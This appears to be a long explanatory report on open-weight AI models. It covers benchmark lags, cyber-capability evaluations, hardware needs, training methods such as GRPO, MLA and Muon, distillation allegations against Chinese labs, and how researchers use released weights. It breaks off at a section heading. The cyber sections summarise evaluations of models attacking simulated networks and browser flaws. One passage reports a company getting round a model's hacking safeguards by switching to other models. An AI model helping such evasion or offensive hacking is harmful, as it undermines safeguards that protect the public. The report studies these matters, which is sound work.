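Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the model scored 55 points, two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which had 58. On version 5 of the benchmark, released four days later, Kimi's score fell to 46, while Opus 5.5 still had 58 and Astra had 57.

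The most likely explanation is that developers train for public tests. Cloutier and colleagues note that a developer can easily build practice exercises that closely resemble a benchmark's tasks. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models do this more aggressively than others. A high score on a famous test is cheap advertising, which gives a company with few customers abroad a strong reason to train for it.

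Secrecy is not the only possible explanation, because the October index also gave more weight to long, realistic tasks. Open models also do not always do badly on private tests. FrontierCode 2.0, one of the new tests, measures whether the maintainers of a piece of software would accept a model's changes. An open DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, scored 28% on it, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews.

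Open models can also score lower because of how testers run them. To keep private questions from leaking, testers often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use another host, which may have set the model up badly. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and checked for setup errors by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on a public science test.

Despite these problems, private tests are probably the better guide for someone choosing a model. Like a private test, a user's own work is usually new to the model, so a public test score that comes from training on similar questions will not fully carry over to that work.

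### The lag in hacking skill

Governments measure cyber skills separately, partly because defenders can use the lag to estimate how long they have before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

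AISI also tested the models on longer attacks. In an exercise called The Last Ones, a model has to break into a simulated company network of about 20 computers by completing 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. That gap is the upper end of AISI's range of four to seven months. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such exercises. It also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

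The institute warned that the smaller lag might not last, because two closed models released in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps. Its next test supported the warning. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

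The difference was larger in a test of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The evaluators tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached it for 20 of the 41 on average.

K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, so its good overall score had hidden a weak area. A model can also be less far behind in one area than it is overall. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. Those comparisons put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking, although yaroslavvb's method gave a general lag of 3.4 months.

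Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the group's own cyber index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model on this index by October 2026 was GLM-5.3, which scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the top of AISI's range, possibly because the index emphasizes exploits, on which K3 did poorly, and probably also because of the jump by closed models in April. *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months in understanding photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

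### Models that nobody outside can use

All these estimates compare released models, but a laboratory may have a better one that it has not released. Cloutier and colleagues point out that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They also calculate that if Anthropic finished Mythos, the model behind Claude Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, it had the model for 114 days before Fable 5 came out.

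Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5 when Amazon published it, so on that assumption it came out about 289 days after Anthropic had finished training a model at least as good. The 289-day figure somewhat overstates the gap, because Amazon must also have finished Ergo before publishing it. But Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The published lags therefore probably understate how far open-weight models are behind the best models in existence.

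Unreleased models matter to the debate about AGI because a laboratory could reach that level internally months before it released anything. A business choosing a model today needs to compare only released models.

### Has an open-weight model ever led?

No open-weight model has clearly led on a broad measure of ability, though a few have come close. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Epoch's estimate for Claude was slightly higher, 130 points to 128, but Epoch treated the difference as too small to be meaningful. Raschka, who uses another index and counts even small differences, puts the same Llama model 71 days behind.

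Open developers have sometimes matched a leading closed model just after the leaders released a newer one. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' measure. By then OpenAI had released o1-preview, a new kind of model that was better at reasoning.

Open models next came close to the leaders in July 2026. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* described K3 as the closest an open model had come since Llama 3. Cloutier and colleagues write that K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their combination of four agent tests. They still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real tasks.

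Kimi K3.1 Pro came second on the old Intelligence Index in October, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights. On the newer index, the best models with published weights at the time scored 32, 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights a week later, the gap fell to about 12 points. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the model had at times ranked fourth.

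Open-weight releases have therefore not themselves advanced the frontier of general ability. If they have brought AGI closer, they have done so mostly by changing what other people could discover, build or pay for.

### What it takes to run one

Published weights are useful only to someone whose machine can hold them all in memory. Each parameter takes two bytes in the common 16-bit format. Storing each parameter less precisely, in 8 or 4 bits, shrinks the model but usually lowers its quality somewhat. The table shows how much memory the parameters alone would need. The sizes of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 come from Artificial Analysis.

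| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1,632 GB | 816 GB | 408 GB |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 1,100 GB | 550 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 1,600 GB | 800 GB |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

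The two Apple desktops that Meta recommends for Muse Spark Open have 1,024 GB of memory in total. That is enough to hold the model at 8 bits per weight, with about 200 GB to spare, but not at 16 bits. Even at 4 bits, Kimi K3.1 Pro would not fit on the two desktops or on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have about 1,130 GB in total.

People who want to run a model on an ordinary computer have to wait for smaller models to improve. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier models from a year earlier or less. Epoch has not listed an update, so it is unclear whether this still holds. Mozilla's 2026 figures for single-chip models show a large performance gap at any one time. A small model that has caught up on test questions may still be worse at long tasks.

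Speed is another obstacle. To produce each token, a machine has to read from memory every parameter the model uses for that token. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion, which take up 42 GB at 8 bits each, so a computer that reads memory at 800 GB a second could produce at most about 19 tokens a second. This is faster than most people read, so it would be fine for a conversation.

Agents process far more text. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at The Last Ones. The model would read many of those tokens rather than write them, and a computer can process the tokens a model reads faster than those it writes. But if the model wrote only a tenth of the 100 million, a machine producing 19 tokens a second would need about six days for a single attempt. Ten attempts in a row would take about two months.

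A data centre can run the ten attempts at once. Its chips have much faster memory, and each time they read the parameters, they can produce tokens for many requests, which lowers the cost per request. They also have more room for an agent's working memory, which grows as the task gets longer. Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in about a million tokens at a time, but storing the intermediate results for that much text takes memory on top of what the parameters need.

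Someone without a powerful computer can use a large open-weight model as soon as a host offers it, and renting this capacity can be cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

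## Do ideas flow from open releases to the leading laboratories, or the other way?

An open release could speed up frontier progress most directly by teaching a leading laboratory something it did not know. Open developers have published several methods that other companies then adopted, but most of the companies that have acknowledged doing so also release open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most of their training methods secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much they have borrowed.

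Ideas also flow from the leading laboratories to open developers, who hire the laboratories' staff, reproduce their inventions and train on their models' outputs. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese companies of using outputs this way on a huge scale. Training on a leader's outputs helps a company keep up but gives the leader no new ideas.

### What weights reveal and what papers reveal

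Anyone who downloads a model learns its architecture, because the weights cannot be run without it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for instance, contains 896 "experts", or sub-networks, and uses 16 of them at a time (Li, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). A rival could find this in the model's files even if Moonshot had never mentioned it. The rival can also study how the model behaves on any input and read all of its written reasoning, which closed services often hide or summarise.

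Weights contain no readable record of how the developer produced them. The training data, reward rules and failed experiments stay private unless the developer describes them, usually in a paper. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek explained its reinforcement learning method and listed two approaches that had not worked for the company. One scored each step of the model's reasoning separately, and the other searched through branching sequences of steps, as a chess program does. Rivals who read the paper can avoid repeating these failures. In its V3 paper, DeepSeek also reported that training the model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research.

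Publishing a paper and releasing model weights are separate decisions. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, and OpenAI built GPT on it. So when an idea spreads after an open release, the weights may have contributed little to its spread.

### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a small model for mathematics, and later used it to train R1. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that determines how much credit to give each answer. A correct answer should change the model a lot if the model usually fails the problem, and very little if it nearly always solves it.

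OpenAI researchers published an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in 2017. It trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how well the model will do. Answers that score higher than predicted get positive credit. The critic is usually another copy of the language model, so it uses a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), because typically only the last token of an answer receives a reward.

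GRPO replaces the critic with a comparison. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a checker gives each one a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The credit for answer *i*, called its advantage, is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

For a group of eight answers, this gives:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
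|---|---|---|
| 0 | no correct answers | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no wrong answers |

A single success on a hard problem earns seven times as much credit as a success on an easy one. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

The training algorithm then makes the tokens in good answers more likely and those in bad answers less likely. To keep any one update small, it limits the credit for each token, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) sets out:

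credit = min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and ε is a small number the developer chooses. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a correct answer had a probability of 10%, raising that probability to 12% increases the credit, but raising it further does not. The algorithm averages these credits over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers in the group. The standard version also penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

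Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains that dropping the critic cuts the number of model copies in memory from three to two. For a model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that saves 64 gigabytes, plus the memory needed to train the critic. But developers who drop the critic usually generate many more answers per question.

Other developers took up GRPO quickly. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere used it for SWE-RL, which trained a model to repair software by comparing its proposed fixes with the ones programmers had made. The model fixed 41% of the software faults in a human-checked test set, the best result among medium-sized models according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Alibaba used GRPO for Qwen3, and Ai2 built on it for Olmo 3. Researchers were still studying GRPO in 2026. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of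 Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines how the difficulty of the training problems affects learning.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed whether they use GRPO in their main models. The method would probably help them less than it helped DeepSeek, because it mainly saves memory and they have far more chips. DeepSeek developed GRPO by modifying a method that OpenAI had published.

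### Compressed attention memory

DeepSeek's second widely noticed advance, multi-head latent attention (MLA), reduces the memory a model needs to process a long text. Language models use attention to draw on earlier tokens when producing the next one. For each earlier token, the model computes a "key", which is used to measure how relevant the token is, and a "value", which holds the information the model may use. It stores both to avoid computing them again. In a long task, these stored keys and values can take up more memory than the weights.

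MLA, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in May 2024, stores a short summary instead. If *h* is the model's internal description of a token, the calculation is roughly:

c = W₁h

k = W₂c and v = W₃c

The model stores only *c*, a short list of numbers, and can recover the key *k* and the value *v* from it when needed. During training, the model learns all three sets of weights, W₁, W₂ and W₃, and so learns what information to keep in *c*.

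DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers, each with 128 attention units called heads. Storing full keys and values for every head would take 32,768 numbers per token per layer. With MLA, the model stores 576, including some that record the token's position. For a text of 100,000 tokens at 16 bits per number, this reduces the memory needed from about 400 gigabytes to 7. The comparison somewhat overstates MLA's advantage, because many models already saved memory by sharing keys and values among heads. With eight shared sets, V3 would need 2,048 numbers per token per layer, about 3.6 times as many as with MLA.

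Moonshot adopted DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) for Kimi K2. DeepSeek could not have released V2's weights and kept MLA secret, because nobody can run the model without implementing it. GRPO is different because it is used only in training. The leading closed laboratories do not publish their attention designs, so a fall in their prices might reflect MLA, a method of their own or better chips.

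### The Muon optimizer

An optimizer is the part of the training algorithm that sets how far to move each weight after the model makes an error. The standard one, AdamW, adjusts the step for each weight separately. Muon, which the researcher Keller Jordan and several collaborators introduced in 2024, calculates the steps for a whole grid of weights together.

Let *M* be the change that recent errors suggest for one grid, or matrix, of weights. Mathematicians can break any matrix into independent directions and a size for each direction:

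M = UΣVᵀ

*U* and *V* describe the directions, and Σ contains the sizes. Muon discards the sizes and updates the weights *W* with:

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

where η sets the overall length of the step. If the suggested change has size 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, using it directly would move the weights a hundred times further in the first direction. Muon moves them equally far in both. This can help because a few strong directions otherwise dominate training, and the model learns slowly from weaker but still useful signals. Computing *U* and *V* exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications, which AI chips do quickly.

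Jordan's group had tested Muon on small models. In February 2025 Moonshot published changes that made it work on larger ones, and reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW. Moonshot later added a limit on attention scores to keep training stable, and called the result MuonClip. According to Li, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, told reporters that the optimizer made training K3 on 20 trillion tokens as effective as training it on 40 trillion. That is the company's own figure, though it is consistent with the earlier report of half the computation.

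Z.ai used Muon to train GLM-4.5. Jordan, who invented Muon, later joined OpenAI, so a leading laboratory could acquire the expertise by hiring him, without using Moonshot's weights. OpenAI has not said which optimizer it uses for its main models.

Moonshot also published a report on attention residuals, a method that changes how information passes between a model's layers. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains the Grok models, publicly praised the report in March 2026. His praise shows that a rival knew of the idea, but xAI may never have used it.

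### Was any of this new to the leaders?

Some people who doubt that open releases speed up AGI argue that a release can save the leading laboratories time only if it contains an insight they lack. They say Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok contained no important new idea about architecture or training, so publishing them made little or no difference.

The argument fits Grok well. xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 with code to run the model but no paper on its training. The model's mixture-of-experts architecture was much like that of Mistral's Mixtral, which had come out three months earlier. But the argument fits Llama less well. Llama 3.1 had a conventional architecture, but Lambert guessed that Meta's long paper on it moved open developers forward by several months. OpenAI and Google had less to learn from the paper because they had already done very large training runs.

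DeepSeek is a harder case for the sceptics, because GRPO and MLA were new to the published literature, though they may not have been new to the leading laboratories. When DeepSeek published R1 and its paper in January 2025, OpenAI had been selling access to models that reason at length for four months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's approach within about two weeks of its announcement. If the rumour is right, the R1 paper could have offered Anthropic a more efficient method but not the basic idea.

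Leading laboratories also learn from each other through private conversations. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) describes Silicon Valley employees swapping technical secrets with friends at other companies. He thinks China's open sharing works better, because many laboratories can build on the same published idea and settle on common standards sooner. Moonshot adopted MLA and Z.ai adopted Muon, which fits his description.

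Even so, the leaders have probably gained something from open releases. Epoch AI points out that large laboratories still follow the academic literature and can copy smaller laboratories, especially when the smaller ones publish their models. Published weights let a rival check that a model is as good as the paper says before using chips to test the method.

A published method can also speed up progress at the frontier without changing which company is ahead. Suppose a leader has 100 units of computing power, a follower has 10, and the follower publishes a technique that doubles what each unit can achieve. The two companies can now do what previously took 200 and 20 units. The leader still has a tenfold advantage, but it will reach the next level of capability sooner. It might even gain more than the follower, because some innovations, including the transformer, save more computing power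 at larger scales.

A leading laboratory could benefit about as much as in this example if Moonshot's figures for Muon hold at the scale of the largest models and the laboratory had nothing as good. Outsiders do not know whether either condition is true. The sceptical argument therefore applies to most releases like Llama and Grok, but nobody has shown that it applies to DeepSeek's or Moonshot's.

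### Learning from a leader's outputs

Distillation moves abilities in the opposite direction when the student belongs to an open developer and the teacher is a leading closed model. In its original form, it uses more than the teacher's text. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student to reduce the following quantity, where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's:

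loss = −Σ p log q

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 5%. The student learns the right answer and also learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Paris. Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute all these probabilities.

A paid service usually returns only the text its model produced. The student then trains to make that text more likely, with a loss of −log *q* for each token, where *q* is the student's probability for the token the teacher chose. Epoch AI notes that this is not strictly distillation, although most people in the industry call it that.

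To distil a model through a service, a developer sends it many questions or tasks, saves the answers, removes the bad ones and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. The teacher model can also grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning, write new practice problems or help build the software in which an agent practises.

Distillation needs little text by the standards of AI training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to distill R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, whereas pre-training uses trillions of tokens. In the results below, AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of expert-level science questions.

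| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored within ten points of its teacher on all three tests. The smallest scored 13 points below the teacher on MATH but 51 below on AIME, so a distilled model can score close to its teacher on one test and far behind on another.

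Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. The Qwen results suggest that, without distillation, the same score on GPQA would take several times more pre-training, and the same score on MATH at least hundreds of times more. Broader evidence points to a smaller saving. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of several reasons. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models it distilled them from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons. But the mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broad abilities by several times.

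### The allegations of 2026

Developers routinely distil their own models, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid such use.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's outputs. It alleged more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, attributing over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

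In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had seen, in a letter that Reuters reported. On September 10 it published more detailed allegations against seven Chinese companies in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
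| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed Kimi customers' requests to Claude and trained on some of the results |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Passed some customers' requests to Claude and extracted its reasoning |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted reasoning and used Claude to clean it for the GLM models |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |

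Anthropic gave no counts in September for the other two companies. It says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a company under another name to resell access to American models and collect the exchanges.

Anthropic says that Alibaba not only copied Claude's answers but also used Claude to study model architectures and build practice environments for reinforcement learning. If so, Alibaba could have learned from Claude's help with research even without training a model on its text. Anthropic also says that Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers did not know that Claude was answering them, and that the forwarded requests contained personal and company data.

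US officials and OpenAI have made similar accusations. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a large scale (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

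### How the accused companies and China replied

Huang denied in July that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to new architecture and training methods, Li reported. Moonshot says that changes to the model's structure made K3 about 2.5 times more efficient to scale up than K2. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and criticised the release of K3, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance. This is stronger evidence than Huang's denial because Ball had no reason to defend Moonshot.

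A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, mocked the charge about Fable 5, writing that Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody owns a copyright in a model's outputs.

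Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs. Moonshot could still have used those outputs in the last stages of training, because post-training can be short. It took nine days for the much smaller Olmo 3. Cloutier and colleagues' figures also imply that Fable first came out in early June, which would have allowed about five weeks. But Anthropic's September report offers little support for Kratsios's specific claim. It describes Moonshot as using mostly Claude Opus, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Z.ai.

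China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American allegations as having no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) and the state-run Global Times. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and accused Washington of trying to suppress competition. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times's questions when the newspaper published its story on the June letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The story quotes Tian Feng, the former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

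These replies mostly dispute that distillation is wrong or important, and they leave open whether the companies did it. Huang and Xian also spoke before Anthropic published its September report, so they were not responding to its details. Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. The company also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the firms it accuses and supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. Still, OpenAI's separate complaint about Moonshot makes it less likely that Anthropic has misread its logs.

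The number of exchanges does not show how much the models improved. If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, as Lambert has suggested for MiniMax's, the total would be about 1.5 trillion tokens, hundreds of times more than DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thought even the 100 billion tokens MiniMax may have collected could noticeably improve a model's post-training. But some exchanges were probably duplicates, failures or grading tasks. Anthropic said in February that the progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the figures from Anthropic and the US government do not measure that contribution.

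A model's style may also offer evidence of whose outputs it was trained on. Researchers have compared the words and phrases that different models overuse, and their results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight such comparisons deserve, and mentions an unconfirmed suggestion that Anthropic's models may have been trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

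### Why it is easier to follow than to overtake

The leading laboratories have far more computing power than most open developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considers whether companies with a tenth of a leader's computing power could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. Of these, only inventing better methods could put them ahead.

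Rivals can copy a new system quickly. A small academic team built a system similar to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of first seeing its results and before DeepMind had published the full method. On one measure of accuracy, the team's system scored about 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Knowing that something is possible encourages rivals to work on it, even if they have to find the method themselves.

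A company that learns a method still has to test it and train a new model. If the final training run takes three months, a follower that starts copying a leader's model in January will match it in April at the earliest, and by then the leader will probably have released a newer one. Copying also doesn't remove the need for research. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs.

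Hiring does not clearly favour the followers either. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, for example, but universities and smaller companies also lose people to the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusting for the cost of living narrows the gap, but the American salaries are still about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

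Epoch AI considers distillation the best explanation for how followers might keep up with leaders, because it helps followers more. But it doubts that a severalfold saving is enough to cancel a tenfold disadvantage. A student model that only imitates its teacher has no examples of how to solve problems the teacher cannot solve. A student can do better by learning from several teachers with different strengths or by training with reinforcement learning.

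Lambert believes that constant distillation explains much of how open models have stayed close to the leaders. Epoch AI's most recent general estimate is that they trail by about four months on average. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as post-training relies more on a model learning from its own trial and error, which requires a follower to have its own chips and software environments for the training.

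A company that catches up cheaply is also better placed to overtake the leaders, because it can start its experiments from a strong model and use the computing power it saved to test new ideas. A shortage of chips may even push it towards efficient but risky designs that a leader would not try on an expensive training run. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the leaders are more likely to make the big discoveries, because testing ideas takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI and Google, for example, developed the transformer-based language model and the reasoning model. Lambert thinks open models would need a fundamental advance to win, such as a way to merge expert models built by different groups or a hundredfold fall in the cost of training.

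The leading laboratories can also make distillation harder. Anthropic now shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and it blocks accounts that appear to be collecting training data. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and one from another American company. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public.

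## What do outside researchers do with released weights?

Outside researchers mostly adapt released models to new tasks, make them cheaper to run and study how they work. Some of this work makes models more capable, and some makes them safer. The available counts suggest that researchers build on models more often than they test them, but several kinds of safety experiment are impossible without weights.

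Most outside researchers use models far below the frontier. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of those published since 2023, 53.6% used at least one open-weight model, and the median size of those models was 8 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 350 times larger, and few universities have the hardware to run it, let alone retrain it. A good small model may therefore be more useful to outside researchers than a very large one.

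### Did LLaMA lead to more research?

A new open model might replace an older one in projects that researchers would have done anyway, which would improve the technology once. If the model also leads people to do more research, the technology could keep improving faster. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) tried to find out which happened after Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023.

Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, followed about 6,400 people who had worked on the code for papers about language models, leaving out Meta's own staff. The study measured their weekly contributions on GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit code, over 21 weeks. The comparison group was about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects unrelated to AI. For each person, Habibi calculated:

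change in activity = (contributions this week − average before the release) / average before the release

The estimated effect is the average change among the language-model researchers minus the average change in the comparison group.

The researchers' activity fell in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model. It then climbed for several weeks and levelled off. The main estimate is a 120% increase, with 135% for academics and 89% for people in industry. The estimates range from 40% to 140%, depending on the method and period.

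These percentages make the increase look larger than it was, because they give everyone equal weight. If one person goes from 1 contribution a week to 4 and another from 40 to 44, the average increase is 155%, but their combined contributions rise by only 17%. In raw numbers, Habibi found about 0.8 extra contributions per person per week. Another estimate from the raw numbers, 1.133, appears to be a ratio, which would mean total activity rose by about 13%.

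The study cannot establish that LLaMA caused the increase. Habibi had no data on who used the model, and the researchers' activity was already growing faster than the comparison group's before the release. LLaMA also came out three months after ChatGPT and 18 days before GPT-4. When Habibi looked only at the days before GPT-4, the increase was smaller but still clear, so GPT-4 probably doesn't explain all of it. Excitement about ChatGPT might explain all of it, since it would have affected language-model researchers much more than programmers outside AI.

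GitHub contributions are also a crude measure of research. They include minor corrections as well as discoveries, and Habibi's figures do not separate safety projects from projects to make models more capable.

### Which models outsiders receive

Habibi also studied which models developers release, using 86 models with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. In simplified form, the calculation was:

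chance of release = α + β × (model's score − best open model's score) + other factors

Habibi estimated β at between −0.010 and −0.011, so a model that led the best open model by 10 points out of 100 was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released. Once Habibi accounted for this lead, the model's own score made almost no difference. For-profit developers were less likely than others to release a model, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to do so than other companies with a similar lead.

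OpenAI and Anthropic built many of the best models and sell access to them, so they might have kept their models closed even without a lead. Whatever the reason, outsiders seldom receive a model far better than the open ones they already have, which limits how much a typical release can add to their research.

### What outsiders build

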